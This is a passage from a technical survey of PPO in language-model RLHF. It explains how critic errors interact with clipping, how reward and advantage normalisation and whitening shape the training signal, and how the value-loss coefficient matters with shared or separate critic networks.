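PPO does not correct the error within a batch. In Yuan and colleagues' algorithm, as in standard PPO, the advantages are computed once, and the policy and critic are then updated on one minibatch at a time. The critic may improve between minibatches or between passes over the data, but the stored advantages still contain its old errors. Each further pass repeats the effect of those errors on the policy until the clipping limit stops it. Manvi and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case, because PPO made two passes over values that the critic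 had computed once, before any policy training. With the ordinary critic at λ = 0, every update in the run used the same fixed set of errors.

Clipping also weakens the guarantee that the baseline error cancels. The cancellation depends on the sizes of the advantages, because a token favoured too strongly in one sample has to be balanced by an alternative favoured even more strongly in another. Once a token reaches the clipping limit, a larger advantage moves it no further, and only the sign of the advantage still matters.

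Hu and colleagues make this point about critic-free methods, whose baseline is the average reward of a group of responses, but the arithmetic is the same for a critic. In their example, a baseline shift adds 10 to the advantage of an action whose true advantage is −5, so PPO allows the action's probability to rise by 20% when it should fall by 20%. This argument works when the batch contains a single sample from that state, which is normal for a half-written response several hundred tokens long. It fails if the batch contains both of the example's two actions in the right proportions. The shift makes both advantages positive, but the two probabilities sum to 1 and can't both rise, so the update still favors the better action.

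Suppose the critic underestimates the value of the current text by 0.3, so that the advantages of tokens A and B are +0.2 and +0.4 instead of −0.1 and +0.1. On the first gradient step, the average is still −0.05, the correct value. But the result changes if the updates continue until they reach the clipping limit. If the policy sampled A, A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If it sampled B, B's probability rises to 0.6 and A's falls to 0.4. A's probability therefore stays at 0.5 on average, and the policy learns nothing on average. With a correct baseline, A's probability would have fallen to 0.4 in both cases.

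This worst case occurs only when updates run all the way to the clipping limit. With small learning rates and few passes, most tokens stay well inside the limit and the baseline error approximately cancels. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes the tradeoff in general terms, noting that clipping keeps several updates on one batch stable but introduces some bias. An unbiased advantage at λ = 1 therefore does not guarantee an unbiased PPO update.

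### Measuring the damage to the gradient

This gives the form of the error but not its size in a real training run. Measuring its size requires a comparison with the true policy gradient, which takes an enormous number of samples to estimate. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, made this comparison on two simulated control tasks: Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, in which it makes a jointed figure run. They gave the whole reward at the end of each episode, as RLHF does apart from the KL penalty.

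Two numbers can describe a gradient estimator. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true gradient. A value of 1 means the estimator points the right way on average, and a bootstrap error can lower $c$. Its noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient from one episode divided by the squared length of the average gradient. This description covers the gradient's direction and ignores its length because popular optimisers such as AdamW largely rescale the gradient anyway.

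For a batch of $B$ episodes, the two numbers predict how well the batch gradient will point along the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The batch gradient is the average gradient plus zero-mean noise, so its component along the true gradient is, on average, $c$ times the length of the average gradient. The noise also makes the batch gradient longer on average, and its expected squared length is $1+\nu/B$ times that of the average gradient. Dividing the component by the length gives the formula, which is accurate as long as the length doesn't vary much from batch to batch.

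A larger batch shrinks ν/B but doesn't change the alignment $c$, so the expected cosine can't exceed $c$. Suppose one estimator uses a critic and is biased, with $c$ = 0.9 and ν = 1,000, and a second is unbiased but noisier, with $c$ = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 1,024 episodes, the expected cosine is 0.64 for the first and 0.45 for the second. With 65,536 episodes, it is 0.89 for the first and 0.97 for the second. The two are equal at a batch size of about 11,800. Similarly, in Wei and colleagues' training runs, PPO generally led at small batch sizes and the critic-free method GRPO often caught up at large ones.

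For each saved policy they examined, they estimated a reference gradient from 8,192 episodes from each of 256 starting states, about two million episodes in total. To check it, they computed the gradient separately on two halves of the data, and the two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.986. They then drew fresh batches of 16 to 65,536 episodes and compared the gradients from PPO's and GRPO's advantages on the same policy. This separates gradient quality from the other differences between two training runs. The cosine formula fitted well, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

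They varied the bootstrapping by tying λ to episode length. In HalfCheetah episodes of 200 actions, their three settings are λ = 0.95, 0.99 and about 0.997. The setting they call heavily bootstrapped, λ = 0.95, is the usual RLHF default.

In HalfCheetah, every version of PPO had lower alignment than GRPO from update 500 to update 5,000. The gap was largest for the heavily bootstrapped version, where it grew as training went on. This is the pattern we would expect from bootstrap error. PPO did have the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic reduced alignment without lowering the noise scale.

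GRPO's noise scale in HalfCheetah rose with episode length, from 144 at 5 actions per episode to 4,032 at 200. Longer episodes therefore make a critic's variance reduction more valuable, but at a fixed λ they also allow more bootstrap error.

It is uncertain how far these measurements carry over to language models. The HalfCheetah policy has only 5,772 parameters, and each PPO setting was trained only once. The cosine also tracks actual progress most closely in these tasks, where each batch is used for one step of fixed length. Wei and colleagues point out that AdamW, averaging over tokens and updates on slightly outdated responses all weaken this link in language-model training. They made a smaller gradient measurement on a 3-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems, but it used only the PPO setting with the least bootstrapping and varied the number of responses per problem,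 so it doesn't show how much gradient alignment a language model loses at λ = 0.95.

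## What do reward scaling and advantage normalisation do to the signal?

Most training programs rescale the reward-model scores before computing GAE, the advantages before using them in the PPO objective, or both. This changes how far a given value error moves the policy. The possible steps come in a fixed order: normalise the scores, clip them, subtract the KL penalty, whiten the token rewards, compute GAE, and whiten the advantages.

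### Normalising and clipping the scores

Reward models differ in the average and the spread of their scores. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation work, validation scores averaged 0.9 with the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 4.8 with the 6.9-billion-parameter one. A learning rate or KL coefficient that suits one reward model may therefore not suit another.

Ziegler and colleagues removed the difference in 2019 by giving the scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

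$$R \leftarrow \frac{R - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's code in 2023 and found that $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of responses written by the pre-trained model. *Don't throw away your value model!*, a paper on using PPO critics to guide text generation, notes that such constants stay fixed during PPO. Throughout the run, a score of +1 therefore means one standard deviation above that model's average.

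Centring also helps the critic at the start of training, because OpenAI's value head initially predicts zero, which is then the starting model's average score. With centring, the fixed score of −1 for responses that don't end properly is one standard deviation below that average.

Dividing by $\sigma_0$ changes the balance between the score and the KL penalty. If $K$ is the log-ratio summed over the response, the total reward becomes

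$$\frac{R-\mu_0}{\sigma_0} - \beta K = \frac{1}{\sigma_0}\big(R - \mu_0 - \beta\sigma_0 K\big).$$

A run with normalised scores and β = 0.05 has the same balance between score and KL penalty as a run with raw scores and β = 0.05 × $\sigma_0$, where $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the raw scores. If $\sigma_0$ is 1.9, the equivalent β is 0.095. The blog post *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* concludes from similar algebra that changing β and the value-loss coefficient can achieve the same effect as score normalisation. This is right if the normalisation constants are fixed, but normalising still saves the trouble of finding a new β for each reward model.

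The effective KL penalty changes during training if the normalisation constants do. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) normalises rewards with running estimates of their mean and variance. If the policy's responses become more alike and the standard deviation of their scores halves, the effective KL penalty βσ halves too. The policy can then drift further from the reference model just as the differences between its scores become small.

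Their recipe, PPO-max, also clips the normalised score to a range from −δ to δ:

$$\tilde R = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{R-\bar R}{\sigma_R},\, -\delta,\, \delta\Big).$$

Clipping stops a single extreme score from dominating a batch, but it also gives the same reward to all responses beyond the same limit. One experiment used δ = 0.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 76% of them lie outside that range, and the reward shows little more than whether a response is above or below average.

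Zheng and colleagues tested these steps on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference to training. Normalising and clipping them made training steadier, but the run with a clipping limit of δ = 0.3 was stable only for a time. Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher rewards, but human evaluators did not necessarily see an improvement. Zheng and colleagues settled on loose clipping with a KL penalty.

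### Subtracting the KL penalty

The KL penalty comes after the clip, so the clip can't limit it. Hugging Face's trainer sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.05. OpenAI's 2019 code starts β at 0.15, then raises or lowers it to keep the divergence near a target of 6. ByteDance's open-source training library, verl, has an option to subtract β times the log-ratio from each token's reward. According to verl's settings guide, *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, the option is off by default and β defaults to 0.001.

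Some programs also set negative KL terms to zero. This removes the small bonus for tokens to which the policy assigns a lower probability than the reference model does, so the KL term can only lower the reward.

### Whitening the token rewards

After the KL step, every token has its own reward. Let $m$ be the mean and $s$ the standard deviation of all token rewards in a minibatch. Full whitening would replace each reward $r_t$ with $(r_t - m)/s$.

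The trouble is with the mean. Adding a constant $c$ to every token's reward adds $c$ times the number of remaining tokens to the return. A positive constant pays the policy for writing more, and a negative one charges it for every word. Subtracting $m$ from the rewards does one or the other, depending on whether the average token reward was negative or positive. (Centring the score itself has no such effect, because each response has one score however long it is.)

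OpenAI's 2019 code therefore adds the mean back after dividing:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m = \frac{r_t}{s} + m\Big(1 - \frac{1}{s}\Big).$$

This leaves the average reward unchanged, but it isn't a pure change of scale, because the constant at the end is zero only if $m = 0$ or $s = 1$. In a test case from Huang and colleagues, rewards from 1.2 to 2.0 become values from 0.05 to 3.15. The largest reward is less than twice the smallest before the operation and about 62 times the smallest after it.

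In RLHF, $s$ is usually below 1 because most tokens carry only a small KL term. For example, if summaries are 53 tokens long and their scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.9, then, ignoring the KL terms, the token rewards have a mean of 0.057 and a standard deviation $s$ of 0.48. The constant added to each token's reward is therefore about −0.06. Ten more tokens lower the total reward by 0.6, which is 15% of the standard deviation of the rescaled scores. Full whitening would lower it by about twice as much, while dividing by $s$ without subtracting the mean would add no such penalty.

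The 2019 code avoided this harm because it sampled exactly 24 tokens for every response in its style tasks, so a constant added the same amount to every return. When Huang and colleagues applied the same whitening function to summaries of varying length, the summaries became shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. At equal length, the models with and without reward whitening did about equally well. The summaries probably became shorter because the trained policies earned positive scores, in which case the constant in the formula would penalise length.

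The blog post argues that reward whitening is also redundant. Its proof assumes that the critic learns the extra term, which is the constant times the remaining length, so subtracting the critic's prediction from the return removes it. But the critic sees only the text so far, so it can at best predict the expected remaining length. If a token leads to a response ten tokens longer than expected, ten times the constant stays in that token's advantage.

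Hugging Face's trainer now leaves reward whitening off by default, and verl's PPO functions don't include it.

### Whitening the advantages

GAE is linear, so multiplying all rewards and values by a number multiplies all advantages by the same number. Advantage normalisation then removes it again:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \bar A}{\sigma_A + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in the batch and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With this step in place, doubling every reward has no effect on the policy update as long as the KL penalty and the critic's predictions double too.

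Advantage whitening does not change the critic's regression targets. verl's code computes the targets from the raw advantages before whitening the advantages. Score normalisation and reward whitening do change the targets because they come before GAE.

The four-token response from earlier shows how much whitening depends on the batch. At λ = 0.95, the successful version had advantages of 0.438, 0.356, 0.585 and 0.300. Whitened alone, they become about 0.17, −0.59, 1.54 and −1.12, so PPO would make two tokens of a successful response less likely. If the batch also contains the failed version, the mean is close to zero and token 2's whitened advantage is +0.84.

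Real batches are far larger, but a program may split them into small minibatches and whiten each one separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the mean and standard deviation are then noisy. Pooling tokens also makes a 1,000-token response count ten times as much towards both statistics as a 100-token one.

These are the main defaults:

| Code | Scores | KL coefficient | Token rewards | Advantages |
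|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.15, then adaptive | Whitened, mean added back | Whitened per minibatch |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Human-written summaries average 0 | 0.05 | Optional whitening | Whitened |
| Hugging Face | As supplied | 0.05 | Whitening off by default | Whitened |
| verl | As supplied | Off by default | No whitening | Whitened over all response tokens |

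*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which proposes an alternative to PPO, notes that Hugging Face's implementation describes advantage whitening as important.

### What happens to a value error

With an exact critic, advantages average zero apart from sampling noise. A batch mean far from zero is therefore a sign of critic error, and subtracting the mean can help. At λ = 1, a critic that is 0.3 too high everywhere lowers every advantage, and therefore the mean, by 0.3, so subtracting the mean removes the error completely.

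At λ = 0.95, subtracting the mean hardly helps. The same offset lowers the last token's advantage by 0.3 but has almost no effect on tokens far from the end. In a 500-token response, the average shift is only −0.012, so the last token's advantage is still 0.288 too low after the subtraction. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the difference between two advantages, so the pressure against ending the response, which comes from that difference, remains.

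Subtracting the batch mean does not remove errors that vary between prompts. Suppose that at λ = 1 the critic's values are 0.4 too low on half of the prompts and exact on the other half. The mean advantage over the batch is then +0.2. Subtracting it halves the error on the first half, but introduces an error of −0.2 on the second, where a token with a true advantage of +0.1 ends up at −0.1.

On a single gradient step, this new error averages out like any other baseline error. It matters more once updates reach PPO's clipping limit, where only the advantage's sign counts. Qi and colleagues object to mean subtraction because it can flip small positive advantages to negative. They argue that this hampers exploration, since the policy learns to avoid tokens that were slightly better than its average.

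Dividing advantages by their standard deviation leaves the ratio of signal to noise unchanged within a batch, but it means that a poor critic weakens the useful part of the update as well as adding noise to it. If the true advantages have a standard deviation of 0.3 and independent value errors have one of 0.4, the estimated advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5. After division, the true part has a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 1.0 if the critic were exact.

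Advantage normalisation amplifies value noise when there is little left to learn. If the true advantages are near zero and the value noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, then the standard deviation of the estimated advantages, $\sigma_A$, is also about 0.02, and dividing by it multiplies the noise by 50. Earlier in the same run, when $\sigma_A$ was 0.5, dividing by it multiplied the noise by only 2. The same value error now moves the policy 25 times as far, unless clipping or the optimiser prevents it.

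Normalised advantages can be large even when the critic is exact. Suppose a response earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, all responses have the same length, λ = 1, and the critic predicts the policy's success rate at every token.

| Success rate | Raw advantage: success / failure | Standard deviation | Normalised: success / failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 / −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 / −1 |
| 90% | 0.1 / −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 / −3 |
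| 99% | 0.01 / −0.99 | 0.0995 | 0.10 / −9.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 / −0.999 | 0.0316 | 0.03 / −31.6 |

The raw advantage of a failure never goes below −1, but its normalised advantage keeps getting more negative as failures become rarer. Every token in the failed response receives this normalised advantage, including the sensible ones.

The usual optimisers, such as AdamW, complicate the case against normalisation because they also enlarge small gradients. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, which covers roughly the last thousand steps with Hugging Face's default settings. Unnormalised advantages will therefore shrink the updates only to the extent that they fall faster than the average does. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters in practice.

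### Removing normalisation from a critic-based recipe

While building their recipe, BPCO, in 2026, Qi and colleagues ran it with and without advantage normalisation. They used the 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. Each of the 1,500 iterations sampled 1,024 responses and made four policy updates. They set λ = 0.99 for the policy and used a critic they had already stabilised with other changes.

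Both versions reached similar training reward. With normalisation, the advantages grew in magnitude as the policy approached full reward, as in the table above. Without it, they stayed small and stable. The version without normalisation also scored higher on the held-out AIME 2025 problems. Qi and colleagues attribute the higher score to gentler updates once the model has nearly fitted the training set, which reduce overfitting.

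This test suits their argument unusually well because the model can already solve the problems and so earns close to full reward. Near full reward, the standard deviation is smallest and normalisation enlarges noise the most.

Their larger test used about 40,300 problems and responses of up to 24,000 tokens. They started from a version of BPCO that worked well, in which the critic also sees the reference answer, and added normalisation back. The advantages again grew during training, but less than before. Training without normalisation improved performance only modestly, probably because the policy was still far from solving all the problems. They still recommend raw advantages as the default.

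They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts, with another language model grading each response against a rubric. BPCO learned faster than their critic-based baseline, but it also confines the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. The baseline doesn't, so the faster learning can't be credited to raw advantages alone.

### Evidence in favour of normalising

The usual argument for normalisation is that it controls step size. Very large advantages can make an update too large, and very small ones can make it negligible. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes normalisation as a way to control the effective learning rate and the variance of the gradient. This matters most when the reward's scale isn't known in advance, as with a newly trained reward model. With a pass-or-fail reward of 0 or 1, raw advantages can't exceed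 1 in size as long as the critic's predictions stay within that range.

Hu and colleagues also argue that batch normalisation doesn't change which policy maximises the batch objective, because it subtracts and divides by the same constants for all samples. They contrast this with GSPO, a critic-free method that divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's group of responses and so changes the prompts' relative weights. Their argument assumes that each update reaches the maximum. PPO takes only a few gradient steps towards it, so the size of the advantages still affects the resulting policy.

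The clearest experimental support comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), which compares PPO with DPO, a method that learns directly from preference pairs. One experiment adds advantage normalisation to plain PPO with a batch size of 64. On APPS and CodeContest, two sets of programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model earns a reward of 10 if its program passes all tests and 0 otherwise. On HH-RLHF, a dialogue task, a 7-billion-parameter model learns from human preferences, and a separate reward model scores the result. The percentages are the shares of problems solved within 5 attempts on APPS and within 1,000 on CodeContest.

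| Task | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 38.6% | 18.0% | 38.1% |
| APPS, interview | 10.1% | 2.4% | 11.4% |
| APPS, competition | 3.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| CodeContest | 12.0% | 7.7% | 15.4% |
| HH-RLHF (reward) | 0.532 | 0.706 | 0.716 |

Without normalisation, PPO made the model much worse at programming. With normalisation, the model scored about the same as before PPO on the introductory problems and slightly better on the harder ones. Larger batches then raised the introductory score to 42.3%.

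These results are compatible with those of Qi and colleagues, because the two experiments test normalisation under very different conditions. The programming rewards run from 0 to 10, so if a tenth of the programs pass, the advantages have a standard deviation of about 3 and normalisation shrinks them, whereas it enlarges them on Qi and colleagues' nearly solved problems. The policy's learning rate was also ten times higher in the programming experiment, so a badly scaled update could do more harm.

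The 2024 experiment doesn't show whether advantage normalisation helped by subtracting the mean or by dividing by the standard deviation. It used λ = 1, where subtracting the mean removes any uniform critic error, and that error could easily have been large in a critic that had not yet adapted to rewards of 0 and 10. Dividing by the standard deviation may have mattered less, since an optimiser like AdamW already compensates for a constant scale factor in the gradient. A run with rewards of 0 and 1, or with mean subtraction only, would have separated the two effects.

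On the one task with human preferences, advantage normalisation added only 0.010, compared with 0.174 from PPO itself, which is weak evidence that a learned reward needs it, at least when the rest of the set-up already works. Zheng and colleagues found that strict limits on the advantages had much the same effect as clipping the rewards, and they preferred to clip the rewards because the advantage limits were harder to tune.

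In two large experiments without a critic, the choice of advantage normalisation made almost no difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation, dividing them by each prompt's own, and not dividing them at all, on an 8-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. All three performed similarly, and the final recipe used the batch version because it was marginally better. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, likewise found no significant effect on test scores or response length.

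Neither experiment had a value head, so neither could show the enlarged value noise that worries Qi and colleagues. The final recipe of the 8-billion-parameter study also drops any problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time, which keeps training away from problems where nearly every response is correct and the standard deviation is close to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation can be riskier when advantages vary within a response, as they do with a critic. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), which penalises a wrong solution only from its first error onwards, reports that the standard deviation across responses sometimes became extremely small and that dividing by it inflated the advantages and hurt performance.

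A fixed scale is a possible compromise. For rewards that vary continuously, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) replaced the division in a critic-free method with multiplication by 6, and training improved faster and reached a higher peak. In PPO, the fixed constants of Ziegler and colleagues work similarly one stage earlier, by bringing an unfamiliar reward model to a known scale once. The advantages can still shrink as the policy has less left to learn.

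## How does the weight on the value loss affect learning?

Whitening gives the policy's training signal a fixed scale, but the critic's squared error still depends on the scale of the rewards. How strongly the critic learns relative to the policy therefore has to be set separately. The value-loss coefficient $c_1$ does this when the policy and critic share a network, while the critic's learning rate and number of updates matter more when they have separate networks.

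### Two losses on the same weights

When the policy and critic share a network, the program minimises the total loss

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c_1 L^{VF},$$

where $L_{\text{policy}}$ is the PPO objective with its sign reversed. Let $g_\pi$ and $g_V$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared weights. A small step of size η along the total gradient changes the policy loss by about

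$$-\eta\big(\|g_\pi\|^2 + c_1\, g_\pi \cdot g_V\big).$$

Training the critic also helps the policy on this batch if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, and reduces the policy's improvement if it is negative. Suppose the policy gradient has length 1, the value gradient has length 20, and the cosine between them is −0.1. The dot product is then −2, and with any coefficient above 0.5 the step makes the policy loss worse. Even when the dot product is zero, the value gradient moves the shared weights, which can change what the model writes for other prompts.

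If the value-loss coefficient is too small, the critic lags behind the policy. In a simplified case where each iteration closes a fraction κ of the critic's error and raises the policy's true success rate by 0.01, the critic's predictions settle 0.01/κ below the true rate. That gap is 0.2 for κ = 0.05 and 0.02 for κ = 0.5. When λ is below 1, a critic whose predictions are too low everywhere encourages the policy to end its responses sooner, so a lagging critic can shorten responses while the policy is improving.

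Faster learning makes the critic's estimates noisier. If the critic trains on one pass-or-fail outcome per iteration, with a success rate near 50%, its random error has a standard deviation of about 0.08 at κ = 0.05 and 0.29 at κ = 0.5. The combined error from lag and noise is smallest near κ = 0.11. A real critic learns from many responses at once, which reduces the noise and lets it learn faster than this.

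At the extreme, the coefficient is zero during policy training. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) trains a value model on preference data and then freezes it, on the grounds that no new reward information arrives once people have finished comparing responses. This is true of the reward model, but the value also depends on what the policy tends to write next, so a frozen critic can become less accurate as the policy changes.

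If the policy and critic share a network and the value loss is weighted too heavily, fitting the returns can overwrite features that the policy needs for writing text. The risk is greatest early in training, when the critic's errors are large and the policy still has all the abilities it acquired in pretraining. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* uses a separate network for the critic for this reason, and an ablation in the paper supports the choice.

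The value head's initial weights affect when this starts. If $e_t$ is the prediction minus the target, the squared error (with a factor of ½) has the gradients

$$\nabla_w = e_t h_t, \qquad \nabla_{h_t} = e_t w,$$

where $w$ is the head's weight vector and $h_t$ the hidden vector it reads. The shared layers receive only the second gradient, which is proportional to the head's weights. OpenAI's 2019 code, which Huang and colleagues reproduced, sets those weights to zero, so the first value update changes the head alone. The shared layers start to feel the value loss as soon as the head's weights grow.

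### The right coefficient depends on the reward scale

If every reward and the KL penalty are multiplied by $k$, whitening removes the factor from the advantages, so the policy gradient stays the same. The critic, however, must predict values $k$ times as large. If it does this with head weights $k$ times as large, its squared error and the gradient that reaches the shared layers both grow by a factor of $k^2$. Dividing $c_1$ by $k^2$ restores the original balance between the value and policy gradients. A coefficient of 0.1 with rewards of 0 and 10 therefore produces the same value gradient in the shared layers as a coefficient of 10 with rewards of 0 and 1. Without whitening, the policy gradient also grows by a factor of $k$, so dividing $c_1$ by $k$ is enough.

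Within a run, a fixed coefficient also gives the value loss less and less relative weight as the policy nears full reward. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the critic predicts the success rate exactly, the mean squared error falls from 0.25 at a success rate of 50% to about 0.01 at 99%, while the whitened advantages keep a standard deviation of 1.

Coefficients from different programs aren't directly comparable. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.ppo* has a default of 0.1 but also halves the squared error, so that default corresponds to 0.05 in the formula Schulman and colleagues published in 2017.

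*SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scale can matter in an experiment with language-model agents. It trained a single network as both policy and critic on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it on a side table. An episode has up to 50 turns and earns a reward of 10 for success. The value prediction is the difference between the raw scores (logits) of two reserved vocabulary entries, read once before each turn, so the network needs no separate value head. An auxiliary loss also trains a prediction made after each turn's action. Both value losses have a coefficient of 0.1, which Liang and colleagues did not tune.

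The value targets are divided by 10 before the regression, and the predictions are multiplied by 10 before the advantages are computed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs, for the full method and for versions with one component removed or changed.

| Version | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.6 | 96.1 |
| Targets not divided by 10 | 80.5 | 85.7 |
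| No auxiliary loss | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| No advantage normalisation | 89.1 | 95.5 |
| One logit instead of two | 89.9 | 92.2 |

Leaving the targets at their original scale did the most damage at both model sizes. This is the closest thing to a test of the coefficient in a current language model, because for a logit difference $v$ and a target $y$,

$$(v-y)^2 = 100\left(\frac{v}{10}-\frac{y}{10}\right)^2.$$

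Using unscaled targets has the effect of raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 10, and it also requires the logits to move ten times as far for the same prediction. Liang and colleagues suspect that the larger logit movement is the problem, since large logit differences could disturb the structure the model learned in pretraining. Their experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of the higher coefficient. A run with unscaled targets and a much smaller coefficient would help, because it would reduce the weight on the value loss while still requiring the logits to move just as far.

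Few studies directly ablate the value-loss coefficient on language models. Common defaults such as 0.1 come more from convention than from measurement, and a value that works with one reward scale may be far from optimal with another.

### Can a well-chosen coefficient make sharing safe?

In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, the most careful early study of this question, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained agents on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. Sharing features between the policy and the critic was essential in these games. But a shared network needs a relative weight for the two losses, and it practically forces the policy and critic to train on the same data for the same number of passes.

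"Phasic Policy Gradient" alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, PPO trains a policy network and a separate value network. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network learns to predict values with an extra head, while a KL penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were. The policy network therefore gains features from value learning, and the two losses don't interfere with each other during policy updates.

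This method learned from fewer samples than PPO in nearly every game, even though PPO used a near-optimal coefficient found by search. Tuning the coefficient therefore didn't remove the disadvantage of joint training. Some of the gain probably came from training the critic more, since more passes in the auxiliary phase generally helped, up to about six. The policy needed only one pass over each batch. PPO did best with three, apparently because the extra passes helped its critic.

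Cobbe and colleagues also tried a version with a single network. In the policy phase, they blocked the value gradient at the last shared layer, so the value loss trained only the value head. In the auxiliary phase, they let the gradient reach all the weights. This version did almost as well as the one with two networks, so the harm seems to come more from applying both losses at once than from sharing weights.

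Two later papers on games and other control problems give further reasons to train the critic differently from the policy. *DNA* (2022) found the policy gradient much noisier than value learning and concluded that the policy needs much larger minibatches. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the policy and critic can't have separate settings like these when they share a network. The value-loss coefficient can change the size of the value gradient, but not the batch size or the number of passes over the data.

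Unlike game-playing agents, language models already have rich features before reinforcement learning starts, so sharing a network with the value function helps the policy less. The main reason to share is to save memory.

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, tested sharing with rewards learned from preferences. They kept one large model frozen and trained it through LoRA, a technique that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. One version had separate LoRA weights for the policy and the critic, and the other used a single set for both. GPT-4 then compared the responses of five differently trained models. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the expected win rates were:

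| Data | Separate LoRA weights | Shared LoRA weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-LLM (instructions) | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-source assistant data | 51.0 | 52.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 61.6 | 43.1 |
| StackExchange answers | 55.4 | 40.4 |
| Average | 55.5 | 46.5 |

The model averaged 48.5 before PPO, so the shared version ended up slightly worse than it started. On StackExchange, it learned to repeat its answers. Ordinary PPO with two separate LoRA models also learned to repeat answers there, so sharing can't be the only cause. Santacroce and colleagues speculate that combining the policy and critic worsens PPO's usual instability. They don't report a search over the value-loss coefficient, and a smaller coefficient might have closed part of the gap.

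The results from SAPO are more favourable to sharing. On ALFWorld, SAPO scored slightly higher than PPO with a separate critic at all three model sizes tested: 94.6% against 93.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, 96.1% against 95.8% at 7 billion, and 98.7% against 97.9% at 14 billion. On WebShop, a simulated online store, its success rates were within 1.3 points of PPO's. It used 15% to 36% less peak memory, and on ALFWorld each iteration took about 23% less time.

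So a shared network can match a separate critic, at least on these tasks. SAPO's value loss applies once or twice per turn, whereas the ordinary RLHF critic makes a prediction at every token, which gives its loss more chances to conflict with the policy. SAPO's reward is also an automatic check of success, so it can be divided by a known maximum. A learned reward model has no such maximum, and its scores would first need a fixed scale like the one Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019.

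### With separate networks, the coefficient mostly cancels

When the critic has its own weights, the policy loss doesn't depend on them and the value loss doesn't depend on the policy's. Schulman and colleagues called $c_1$ irrelevant in this case. With plain gradient descent that would be too strong, because multiplying the value loss by 0.1 would make every critic step ten times smaller. But most language-model training uses Adam or AdamW, whose step for each weight is

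$$\Delta w = -\alpha \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here α is the learning rate, $m$ a running average of the gradient, $v$ a running average of its square, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $c_1$ multiplies every gradient, $m$ grows by $c_1$ and $v$ by $c_1^2$, which gives

$$\Delta w = -\alpha \frac{c_1 m}{c_1\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} = -\alpha \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon/c_1}.$$

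When Adam trains a separate critic, the coefficient $c_1$ affects the step size only because Adam adds ε to the denominator of its update. In a critic with 7 billion weights and a gradient of norm 1, a typical gradient entry is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering $c_1$ from 1 to 0.1 then shrinks the step by less than 1% if ε = 10⁻⁸, but to about a fifth of its size if ε = 10⁻⁵, because ε is then about as large as the gradient entries. The openly reproduced Reddit summarisation work used a coefficient of 0.1 with a separate critic, so the coefficient probably mattered much less there than it would have in a shared network.

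The critic's learning rate, then, mainly determines how much weight its training gets. Current recipes set it higher than the policy's. Yuan and colleagues used $2\times10^{-6}$ for the critic and $10^{-6}$ for the policy. Qi and colleagues kept verl's defaults of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$ for their small mathematics experiment. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for long mathematical and scientific reasoning, set the critic's learning rate five times as high as the policy's. It also made two passes over each batch for the critic and one for the policy, so at the same minibatch size the critic takes twice as many steps.

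The usual justification for training the critic faster than the policy comes from actor-critic theory, which Shen and colleagues cite. The critic estimates the value of the current policy, so it should adapt faster than the policy changes. However, the same learning rate affects the two networks differently. The policy loss gives no further gradient for a token once its probability reaches the clipping limit, while the critic has a target for every token and may be far from it.

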